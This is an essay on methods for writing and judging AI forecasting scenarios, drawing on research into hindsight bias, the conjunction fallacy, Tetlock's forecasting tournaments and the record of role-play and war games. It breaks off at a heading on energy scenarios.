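The Marlins were playing their first season, and hardly anyone thought they could win. Explaining how the Marlins might win barely changed the estimate for the Expos. By analogy, a writer who tries to explain how hand-written rules alone could overtake language models by 2028 may remain just as confident in language models. A system that combines neural networks with rules would be a better alternative to consider, because the writer can more easily explain how it might succeed.

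Asking people for too many reasons can also make an alternative seem less likely. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and colleagues (2002) that reused the British-Gurkha war from Fischhoff's original work. People who listed two thoughts about an alternative ending found it more likely, but those who had to list ten found it less likely. The last few reasons are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the ending is far-fetched. Asking a scenario team for one or two good reasons is therefore safer than asking for a long list.

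Munnich and colleagues tested 112 online workers and 166 psychology students and found little hindsight bias in either sample. They suspect that explaining an alternative, which everyone did before giving ratings, had already removed it. But no group skipped that task, so it is hard to tell whether they are right or there was little bias to begin with.

Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed research on hindsight bias and concluded that considering alternative causes can reduce it. That seems right for short judgements by people with nothing at stake, but an AI scenario team works for months and may have a reputation to defend. Expertise may offer some protection, since among the fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball shifted less.

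### Imagining failure and working backwards

In a *premortem*, the leader of a team that has finished a plan asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed. Each member writes down reasons for the failure alone, and the team then reads them aloud. For a scenario, the leader might say, "It is 2031, and our story was badly wrong." The exercise takes about an hour. By having the leader ask for faults, it is meant to help teams that have become too confident in a plan or whose members keep their doubts to themselves.

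Some evidence supports the kind of reasoning it relies on. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. People neglected other possible causes of an effect when they reasoned from a cause to that effect, but not when they reasoned from the effect back to a cause.

The question "If a company trains a much larger model, how likely is the model to learn on the job?" will probably lead to an answer about larger models only. If the question is instead "An AI system has learned a job by doing it. How likely is it that a larger model was the reason?", people also think of other routes, such as a better form of memory or a new training method.

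This support is indirect, because the participants did not write plans or scenarios. A premortem also asks people to explain an event as though it had happened, which is what raised the fans' estimates for the Expos. A premortem should therefore be good for finding causes of failure but bad for estimating how likely failure is. A team that wants to estimate that probability could first explain a success as well.

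In *backcasting*, the writer chooses a future and works backward to the present, asking what must have been true a year earlier, then a year before that. This method can reach futures that a writer would never reach by always picking the most likely next event.

A writer who finds one route from a chosen future back to the present will be tempted to stop there, which produces another technology tree with only one path. The writer can avoid this by naming at least two things that could have led to each step and keeping both until there is a reason to drop one. If the chosen future is one in which AI tools remain under close human control, the step before it might be a treaty or an insurance industry that refuses to cover autonomous agents, and these would require different policies now.

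The other weak point of working backwards from a future is the choice of that future. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for discussions that focus only on the utopian and dystopian extremes. A team that works backwards only from those extremes will learn little about the many futures between them.

### Techniques from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem for longer than AI forecasters, and they teach analysts formal procedures for it. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, the analyst draws a grid of hypotheses and evidence, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis or conflicts with it. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is supposed to stop people from collecting support for the answer they already prefer.

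The idea resembles the physicist John Platt's "strong inference." As Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe it, a scientist first generates plausible alternatives, then gathers data that distinguish between them.

Trials of the grid have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who used no set method. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, improved accuracy substantially.

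*Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, an older laboratory study, suggests a reason. People tried to find the hidden rule behind a sequence of playing cards. Those told to generate several hypotheses still mostly played cards that would confirm their guess. People were better at discovering the rules if they were also told to disprove their hypotheses, or if they had a partner whose job was to do so. Listing alternatives may therefore be of little use unless someone also tries to disprove the favoured one.

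Practice could help more than filling in a form. Sellier and colleagues (2019) studied training games that warn players about biases, then give them personal feedback and repeated practice. Trained people later made better decisions in a business case, apparently because they put less effort into confirming their first idea. The result is promising, but a case with a better and a worse answer is easier to learn from than a scenario about 2035.

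The easiest way for a scenario team to apply this research is to appoint a critic whose only task is to show that the leading approach in the draft could stall. The critic should come from outside the group that wrote the draft and should see it while there is still time to change the plot.

### Separate teams and different starting conditions

A more expensive method is to have several teams write from different premises. One team might assume that larger language models keep improving until 2032, another that they stop improving in 2027, and a third that customers come to prefer narrow services. The teams don't communicate until each has finished a full draft. This guards against the whole group settling on one story early. It also guards against the influence of shared advisers, which makes many published AI scenarios less independent than they look.

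Three teams cost about three times as much as one. The evidence for the method is also weaker than its popularity with planners might suggest. The card experiment supports having a partner who argues back, which is different from having a second team that works alone. And a team that must assume a premise can't show that the premise is likely. The most useful result would be a recommendation that appears in every draft. If all three teams conclude that companies need to guard their systems better against theft, for example, that advice doesn't depend on how capable language models can become.

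Games allow a stricter comparison. Bartels (2020), as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes four kinds of game that can inform policy. One kind is used to draw out experts' beliefs about how a problem works, another to look for new options, and a third to judge players against a standard. In the fourth kind, *alternative conditions* games, the designers change the situation in which players decide and compare what the players do.

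A designer who suspects that players race because the technology tree rewards whoever has the most chips could test this by running ten games with the same rules, but adding a rival approach that needs few chips to the tree in five of them. The designer would assign groups to the two trees by coin toss and use the same facilitators for both, since their rulings affect the story so much. The designer would then count how many games with each tree end in an agreement to slow down.

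With only ten games, a designer could detect the tree's effect only if it were very large. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more games. If the tree made no difference and each game had a 40% chance of an agreement, the two sets of five would still differ by two or more agreements about a third of the time.

Past changes to Intelligence Rising can't substitute for such a test. Its designers changed several rules at once when they moved the game online. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", but they left the games that used it out of their study of 43 games. The facilitators say players' knowledge of AI risk grew over those years, so comparing games with and without the policy tree would also compare players with different knowledge.

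### A dated record of rejected branches

These procedures help later readers only if the team saves the options it considered. For each branch point, a *record of rejected branches* lists the options the team dropped, the date, the reason, a rough probability, and what would change the team's mind. Keeping the record takes a few minutes per decision.

The written record protects against faulty memory, since scenario writers are probably no better at recalling their own predictions than the people in the study of President Nixon's trips. According to the essay *Hindsight bias*, the test of a model is how much probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and people who know the outcome overestimate that probability. Warning them doesn't help, according to the essay, so they have to write their predictions down beforehand.

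Later readers can also use a record to tell whether a team missed a path or considered it and judged it badly. The first error calls for more varied sources of ideas, and the second for better judgement. The main obstacle is that people don't fill in forms. Even the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who had designed the game, skipped their own forms after most games. To make sure that teams keep records, a publisher could refuse to release a scenario without one.

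### Revising a scenario

The technology tree in the following scenario has only one path. A larger language model leads to week-long independent work, which leads to learning on the job, which leads to automated research.

> In 2027 the leading American company trains a language model ten times larger than its last one. The model can work alone for a week. In 2029 a still larger model learns new jobs as it does them, and firms begin to replace office staff. By 2031 copies of the next model do most AI research. China has fewer chips and falls two years behind.

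Someone revising a scenario can start by replacing each method in the plot with the ability it is meant to produce. For example, "a still larger model" could be replaced with the ability to learn new jobs while doing them. The reviser then looks for other believable routes to that ability, asks what happens if nobody reaches it, and chooses a public event that would show which route had worked.

> In 2027 the leading American company trains a language model ten times larger than its last one. The model can work alone for a week, but in its second month in a job it repeats the mistakes it made in the first. The company bets that a larger model will fix this. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips tries a smaller neural network that writes rules for itself as it works and checks them against results. Several European firms stop waiting and sell narrow services, which their engineers retrain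 every month. In 2029 an independent institute begins a yearly test in which each system spends thirty days in an unfamiliar office job and examiners score the last five days. If a larger model passes first, firms begin to replace office staff, copies of the model do most AI research by 2031, and China falls two years behind. If the smaller, rule-writing system passes first, chips matter less, and the Chinese laboratory leads for about a year until American companies copy its method. If no system passes by the end of 2031, firms buy narrow services, and jobs that rarely change disappear quickly while jobs that require a lot of learning on the spot survive.

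The record that goes with the revision might contain these entries:

| Branch dropped in October 2026 | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules alone pass the test | Decades of work on Cyc produced no clear sign of general ability | A rule-based system does well in jobs its authors had not prepared for |
| A brain emulation passes the test | Nobody has emulated a human brain, and five years is very short | A working emulation of a small mammal's brain |
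| Two systems pass in the same year | Would add length without changing the advice | Two laboratories report similar partial results |

The first draft attributed China's lag to chips, but the lag followed from the draft's assumption that only larger models could learn on the job. A minister who read that draft might have focused the country's entire effort on controlling chip exports. After reading the revision, the minister would also want to know which foreign laboratories are working on systems that need few chips.

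The revision is more than twice as long and has less momentum. It is also still biased towards neural networks, which every route uses somewhere, because the writer could not think of a believable route without them. A critic can at least use the table to see where to begin.

### Space on the page and probability

One objection is that the revision misleads readers. The money, the chips and most of the researchers are devoted to language models, yet these models fall short in two of the three endings. Readers may assume that three endings of similar length are about equally likely, much as Shell's managers took the middle scenario for a best guess.

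Writers can keep alternatives open by deciding separately which paths to describe and how probable each one is. Suppose a writer gives the larger model a 60% chance of passing first and the rule-writing system 15%, which leaves 25% for no system passing by the end of 2031. The scenario should state each probability beside its ending. The length of an ending should depend on how much a reader could gain by preparing for it. If preparation would save a government $2 billion in the 60% case and $10 billion in the 15% case, the expected savings are $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion, so the less likely path deserves at least as much space.

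This will not satisfy planners who refuse to state probabilities at all, but a writer who follows their advice has no good reply to the objection. Stated probabilities also don't fully determine how likely an outcome feels to readers. Windschitl and Young (2001) asked people for their gut sense of how likely they were to win imaginary raffles. Someone with 40 of 100 tickets has a 40% chance whether one rival holds the other 60 or six rivals hold ten each, but winning tends to feel less likely against a single strong rival than against several weak ones.

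Describing many losing approaches could therefore do the opposite of what the objection predicts. If a writer splits the 40% that doesn't go to larger models among eight small paths, the leading approach may look safer than it is. Printing the rivals' total next to the leader's share ("60% larger models, 40% anything else") should reduce this effect. The Marlins result also suggests that adding rivals can backfire, since readers who struggle to believe in a rival may become no less sure of the favourite. A writer will therefore do more to keep readers' minds open by describing one or two rivals they can believe in than by giving equal space to every approach that ever lost.

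## Does working through scenarios improve people's judgement?

A scenario with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of happening in full. But readers mostly notice whether the story makes sense, so an extra detail can make it more convincing even when it lowers that chance.

Scenarios could therefore make people's judgement worse, but they could also improve it by bringing to mind possibilities people would otherwise miss. Psychologists have found some evidence of both effects.

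### Why detail is convincing

The probability that two things are both true is never higher than the probability of either one. For example, rain and a late train together can't be more likely than rain alone, because it rains whenever both happen. People who judge a combination more likely than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, apparently because a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda.

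Some psychologists think the students understood probability but read the question differently, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error became less common, but 57% of a new group of 75 still made it. So the wording probably explains only part of the original result.

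Students also made this error when money was at stake. In another test, they could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one, which had a more natural-looking share of green.

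Among 103 physicians, an average of 91% made a similar error about a patient's symptoms. Statistical training helped more than medical expertise. When students rated both statements about Linda on a nine-point scale, 82% of those with no statistics background made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

Scenarios link events by cause and effect, which makes it more tempting to judge a combination of events more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The combination was chosen by 58%. Only 29% of another group chose it when the man over 55 was someone unrelated in the same survey, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

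The most relevant of these experiments took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The estimates from 245 students were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

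Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. Reading about the invasion may have made a break in relations seem too likely. Or the other group may not have thought of Poland, which would have made their 0.14% too low. In that case, the scenario drew attention to a possibility that forecasters would otherwise have missed, as Kahn wanted scenarios to do.

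Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause tends to raise people's estimates of an outcome's probability when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely and would not have come to mind unprompted. Scenario writers look for causes like this. In *AI 2027*, for example, China's theft of an American system gives readers a reason to expect an arms race. Someone who had never considered theft may be right to think a race more likely after reading about it. But the theft and the race together are still less likely than a race, whatever its cause.

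Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is possible and help set limits on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because scenarios make a plan seem more likely to succeed than to fail. Success is easy to narrate as a series of likely steps, but a plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

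### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Dividing an event into cases can also make people overestimate its probability, even when they don't compare it with anything else. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely, and listing the ways it could fail to happen makes it seem less likely. People's separate estimates usually add up to 100% when a question has two possible answers, but tend to exceed 100% when it has more.

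Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that one company will dominate AI in 2032. She then imagines four ways this could happen and gives each 15%, which makes 60%. She divides the other outcome, in which no company dominates, into only two cases and gives each 50%, which brings her total to 160%. When she scales everything down to 100%, the chance of domination becomes 37.5%, nearly twice her first answer. She has no new information about AI companies, and her estimate would have fallen if she had divided the other outcome more finely.

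The choice of scenarios can have the same effect. Three of the five scenarios in the Ottawa exercise featured superintelligence by 2030. An official who gave each of the five a probability would probably give superintelligence a higher total than if asked directly how likely it was.

Dividing an event into cases doesn't always raise the probability people give it. In some experiments, people who saw only unusual cases gave the whole event a lower probability than people who saw no cases. A list of far-fetched routes to AI dominance might therefore make dominance seem less likely.

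The inflation is also weaker when people estimate how often something happens, and people commit the conjunction fallacy much less when they think about numbers of people instead of probabilities. A doctor can do this by picturing 100 similar patients. It is harder for an AI forecaster, who would have to picture 100 similar worlds when nobody has observed even one that has gone through the change in question.

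### Tetlock's experts and the future of Canada

Philip Tetlock gave political experts an exercise much like the adviser's, as part of a project that ran for almost 20 years and led to his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience, but that simple rules predicting the recent past would continue did better than they did.

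The experts' accuracy varied mainly with how they thought. Tetlock called some of them *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, and others *foxes*, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes were more accurate, and they were more willing to change their minds and to see the case for opposing outcomes. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

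In the scenario exercise, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. The probabilities they first gave added up to 100%. He then had them give a probability to each of many combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. The average total rose to 158%, and to 209% among the foxes.

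The experts then had to adjust their estimates so that they added up to 100% again. The foxes' adjusted estimates still differed from their original ones, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. This is probably because foxes can find something plausible in almost any branch, whereas hedgehogs dismiss branches that don't fit their theories. Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes without making the hedgehogs more open-minded, and he suggests that people who recommend scenarios or premortems should consider the possible harm.

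The warning is fair, but Canada stayed together, so any method that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to look bad on this question. If Quebec had left, the same inflated estimates might have looked like foresight. Collins also doesn't say how many experts took part, so it is hard to know how reliable the difference between foxes and hedgehogs is.

Historians who consider alternative pasts could make the same mistake. Someone who lists six ways in which neural networks might have stayed marginal after 2012, and finds each fairly plausible, may conclude that their success was a fluke. Making the list would counter hindsight bias, but could easily lead the historian to overestimate the chance that neural networks would have stayed marginal. To detect this, the historian could estimate that chance before making the list, then compare it with the sum of the probabilities given to the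 six.

### A randomised test of scenario training

Tetlock later worked on a larger test, in which some forecasters were randomly chosen to learn to use scenarios. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the results of experiments that their group ran on its forecasters.

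In the first year, 1,593 people were randomly assigned to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

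The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were spread, or to work in teams of up to 25. Participants then gave probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers measured errors with the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between each probability and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

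For questions that stayed open for at least a month, the average scores in the first year were as follows.

| How people worked, and when they forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, first week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
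| Saw others' forecasts, middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Saw others' forecasts, last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. If the two kinds of training worked equally well, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about one time in 40.

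Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week. By the middle weeks its advantage had almost vanished, and in the last week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. This would make sense if imagining possibilities is most useful before the news has ruled many of them out. But the differences are small, and Mellers and colleagues did not test this pattern separately.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found a different result in data from the same year of the tournament. Their sample was smaller and included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. The 152 people without training averaged 0.42, while the 113 with scenario training and the 119 with probability training both averaged 0.38. The sample appears to contain only people who worked alone, the group for whom the two kinds of training had the closest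 results in the table above. The safest reading is that both kinds of training helped and that probability training was at least as good as scenario training.

Neither helped much. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always assigned a probability of about 54% to the right answer would score 0.42, and raising that to about 56% would improve the score to 0.38. But that is a good improvement for 45 minutes, and it was still measurable months later.

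This result seems to conflict with that of Tetlock's Canadian exercise, perhaps because the two groups did different things. Tetlock's experts had to put a probability on each of many detailed branches. The tournament's trainees learned a general way of thinking, which included a warning about the mistake the experts made. Nobody can tell from the first year how much of the gain came from imagining futures and how much from that warning.

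According to Chang and colleagues, the researchers merged the scenario and probability lessons into one module in the second year, so the gains of 6% to 12% that followed could have come from either set of lessons.

The fourth year provides a hint, because trained forecasters could then tick a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison with similar cases were more accurate, with an average score of 0.17, than those based on "wildcards", meaning accidents and other surprises, which averaged 0.40. Forecasters chose their own questions and their own reasons, so comparisons with past cases may have been easier to make on easy questions. If the comparisons do help, forecasts about AI are at a disadvantage, because similar cases are scarce.

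Working in teams made more difference than either kind of training. In the last week, untrained teams scored 0.22, compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone. The teams had also received advice on how to work together, so discussion may not explain the whole difference. People usually discuss scenarios in groups, so an organiser who finds that a workshop improved participants' forecasts should check whether an ordinary discussion of the same length would have improved them as much.

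### From accuracy to decisions about AI

Most organisations that use scenarios want better decisions, and a less accurate estimate can sometimes lead to one. Suppose a minister could spend $30 million to prevent the theft of an AI system, and a theft would cost $1 billion. Prevention is worth the money if the chance of theft is above 3%. The true chance is 4%, but the minister thinks it is 2% and does nothing. A vivid scenario then raises the minister's estimate to 8%, which is further from the truth but leads the minister to pay for prevention, the right decision. If the true chance had been 1%, the same scenario would have led the minister to spend $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

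Managers may leave a workshop more confident in a plan, or prefer a more flexible investment, without having become better at judging what will happen. Researchers who study managers therefore have to say whether they measured confidence, choices or accuracy. Tetlock and the tournament researchers measured accuracy, while the experiment in which students bet on the die measured their choices.

Judging by the experiments, a team that needs probabilities should estimate them directly, using past cases where there are any, before it reads or writes any scenarios. It can then use the scenarios to find causes that the estimates left out. The team has reason to revise an estimate if it finds a new cause, but not if it has only read a more detailed account of a cause it had already counted. If it still wants a probability for every branch, it should split all the outcomes to about the same level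 of detail.

That last precaution matters in AI because both sceptics and people who expect a takeoff can overestimate the chance of the outcome they expect. Tetlock's experts overrated the chance of change. A sceptic could list shortages of data, chips and electricity, new laws, a war in Taiwan and a loss of investor confidence, and come to think a slowdown almost certain. Someone who expects a takeoff could list new training methods, cheaper chips and AI systems that design their successors, and become just as sure of a takeoff.

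The experiments also cover much shorter periods than most AI scenarios. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for more than 418. The experts in Tetlock's earlier work mostly forecast one, three or five years ahead.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) returned to questions from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully scored until 2022. In a draft of the study, *Long range subjective probability*, they write that they chose national borders and the spread of nuclear powers to give forecasters a "sporting chance", since these change slowly and for known reasons. AI changes quickly, and people disagree about the reasons. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy declined faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage in short-range forecasts.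 It would therefore be worth checking whether AI specialists beat other informed people on questions about next year before trusting their forecasts for the 2040s.

A similar trial of AI scenarios would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read a set of scenarios, learn to use past cases or do neither, then score their forecasts of AI events over the following year. But the trial would need far more people than a normal workshop. Researchers detected the tournament's gain of 0.04 with over 100 people in each group, while the Ottawa exercise had about 30 participants in total.

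## How often have scenarios and role-plays outside AI matched events?

Nobody can work out how often scenarios and strategic games come true, because there is no complete record of them. The available evidence is a series of experiments on real disputes, a few famous military games, and some old forecasts that researchers later checked. Role-play does best in the experiments.

### Acting out real disputes

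Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real disputes to test three ways of predicting how a dispute will end. Artists wanted financial support from their government, the manufacturer Philco proposed a new distribution arrangement to retailers, and American football players wanted a larger share of their league's revenue. Managers at British Steel disagreed about investing in new plants, a drug company's board was in dispute with the people who took one of its drugs, and nurses went on strike over pay.

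All participants read a description of a dispute and chose the outcome from a short list. Some, mostly students, just used their judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, could apply whatever they knew. Others, also mostly students, played the people involved and argued it out, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

| Dispute | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
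|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average correct** | **27%** | **28%** | **37%** | **64%** |

In five of the six disputes, most of the role-playing groups reached the real decision. The artists' case was the exception, but nearly all the groups in that case reached the real decision or a similar one.

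The game theorists did well only on the drug company case, in which the role-players all acted as board members and nobody played the company's customers. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) left that case out and found that game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, while role-play was right 61%.

Experts who relied on judgement alone did little better than students or chance. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management to predict how eight disputes would end. The experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for students and 28% for chance. Experts with less than five years' experience did slightly better than the rest. Asking students to imagine 100 similar disputes and say how many would end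 each way didn't make their predictions more accurate.

Thinking about the other side's position is not enough either. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports a test in which people considered the parties' roles without acting them out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and second-year students 33%. Interaction seems to matter, perhaps because one person can't work out how several people will keep reacting to one another. But the role-players also had a group discussion, which most of the others did not, so a fairer comparison would include groups that discussed the dispute for an hour without taking roles.

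### Were the disputes a fair test?

Armstrong was not a neutral judge of this work, because he had long promoted role-play and had done or summarised the research behind 119 of the 158 role-plays in Green's comparison. He also says that he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he promised to accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. However, the 39 role-plays that Green ran himself, on the steel and nursing disputes, were about as accurate as the older ones.

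Six disputes is also a small sample. Armstrong calculates that if role-play and game theory were equally accurate, a result like this would occur about 3% of the time. He also considered whether the disputes had interested researchers because they were hard to judge, which would make unaided judgement look bad. Role-play cut errors by about half in both the three easiest disputes and the three hardest, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain its advantage.

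That check can't show whether the researchers overlooked disputes in which role-play would have failed. Armstrong mentions a dispute outside the six, a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and a publisher. Role-play gave a 42% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and unaided judgement gave 12%. The contract was cancelled, so the outcome role-play rated most likely was wrong, though it gave much better warning than unaided judgement did.

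Green used obscure or disguised disputes so that people couldn't answer from memory. This was necessary, but it removed an advantage that real experts often have. A labour specialist who has watched the same two negotiators for years knows things that a short description leaves out. The experiments therefore test general expertise better than they test detailed knowledge of a particular case.

The descriptions may also have hinted at the outcomes, because a writer who knows how a dispute ended may give more space to facts that point to that ending. For the drug case, Armstrong invented details to make it obvious how extreme the case was. He was more careful with the football case and used only articles from before the negotiations. But any hints must have been subtle, since people who read the same material without acting it out mostly did no better than chance.

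The comparison is least convincing as a test of game theory itself. Green wrote to 558 people, and only 21 sent usable forecasts. Five economics students gave the explanations an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. Some critics suggested that other kinds of dispute would suit game theorists better, so Green later added three of those kinds. Across eight disputes, the game theorists were right 31% of the time and role-players 62%.

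Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested "structured analogies", in which forecasters work systematically from similar past disputes. These forecasts were right 45% of the time, so past cases help with prediction even in disputes between people, though less than acting the dispute out does.

### One dispute and decades of technology

Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play can forecast better than unaided judgement in certain situations. Their own AI games are very different from those situations. Players propose actions freely, a facilitator makes rulings, and the games cover between 4 and 16 years.

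In Green's experiments, the real outcome was always on the list of possible outcomes. Participants also knew who was involved, what each side wanted and what they were arguing about. In a game about AI in the 2030s, the most important company may not exist yet, and the designers may not have thought to include the decision that matters.

Role-players in a game that covers decades also have to predict a long chain of decisions correctly. If they had a 62% chance of predicting the outcome of each of six disputes, they would get all six right about 6% of the time. In practice they would probably do worse, because an early mistake would leave them playing out a later dispute that never happened.

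Negotiations between players also cannot show whether a technology will work. The experiments support using role-play for narrower questions, such as whether two AI companies and a regulator will agree on a particular safety test this year.

### Military games and the missing failures

Before New Zealand's electricity market changed in 1999, Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the competing generators. In these roles, the executives behaved so differently from what they had expected that the company ignored the result. A Contact Energy manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

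People remember and repeat stories like this because the game's prediction was right. A company has much less reason to tell a researcher about a role-play that predicted nothing. The military record has the same problem because it consists mostly of famous examples.

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played more than 100 war games with Japan as the enemy. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, later said that because of the games, nothing in the war came as a surprise except the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots. This is probably the best-known claim that games can predict a war.

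Nimitz's recollection is also a poor way to score the games. He was judging his own navy's preparation from memory, long after he knew what had happened, and he had no baseline. With so many games, some were likely to resemble whatever followed. The war surprised American officers in other ways, starting with Pearl Harbor. In 1942 they also badly underestimated the range of Japanese torpedoes. A better argument for the games is that they helped planners see how hard it would be to send the fleet straight across the Pacific, and so prepare for a slower advance from island to island.

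Japan's navy held a war game before the Battle of Midway. According to the usual account, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers, and Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge of the game, overruled him. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle in June 1942. The story comes largely from Mitsuo Fuchida, an officer whose recollections historians have found unreliable on other matters. If it is right, the umpire's original ruling was a useful warning.

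The Sigma games on Vietnam are better evidence because they were played before the events and left written records. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two in 1964, with officials and officers playing both sides. In the September game, bombing North Vietnam did not make its leaders give up, and the American side was drawn towards a larger war. The United States began sustained bombing in 1965 and had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam by 1968, but the North still did not give up.

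The players were right about the main mechanism. But George Ball, a senior State Department official, made a similar argument in a memo in October 1964, so it is hard to tell how much the game added to what a sceptical expert already thought. *Role Playing* (2020) says role-play has forecast the outcomes of many important conflicts. Its examples start with the journalist David Halberstam, whose history of the war made the Sigma games widely known. A list of examples can show that role-play sometimes works, but not how often.

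To measure how often games matched events, researchers would need a list of every game that made a checkable prediction. Suppose armed forces played 100 games, and each had a 5% chance of resembling a later war by luck. On average, five would seem to have predicted a war, and historians might hear of only those five. Nobody knows how many real games historians have not heard of. Many remained secret, and others explored wars that never began, so there is nothing to compare them with.

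### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Published lists of forecasts avoid part of this problem because readers can see the failures as well as the successes. *The Year 2000* (1967) listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included home computers and pocket telephones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night.

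In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of the whole list by a panel of judges. They found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct.

The list was complete, and the judges had not written it, but they had to interpret some vague entries. They also had no baseline, such as a list by ordinary engineers from 1967. As a rough standard, if Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, about 80 of the 100 should have happened. By that standard they were badly overconfident in general but about right on computers, where costs kept falling and performance kept rising.

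### Energy scenarios

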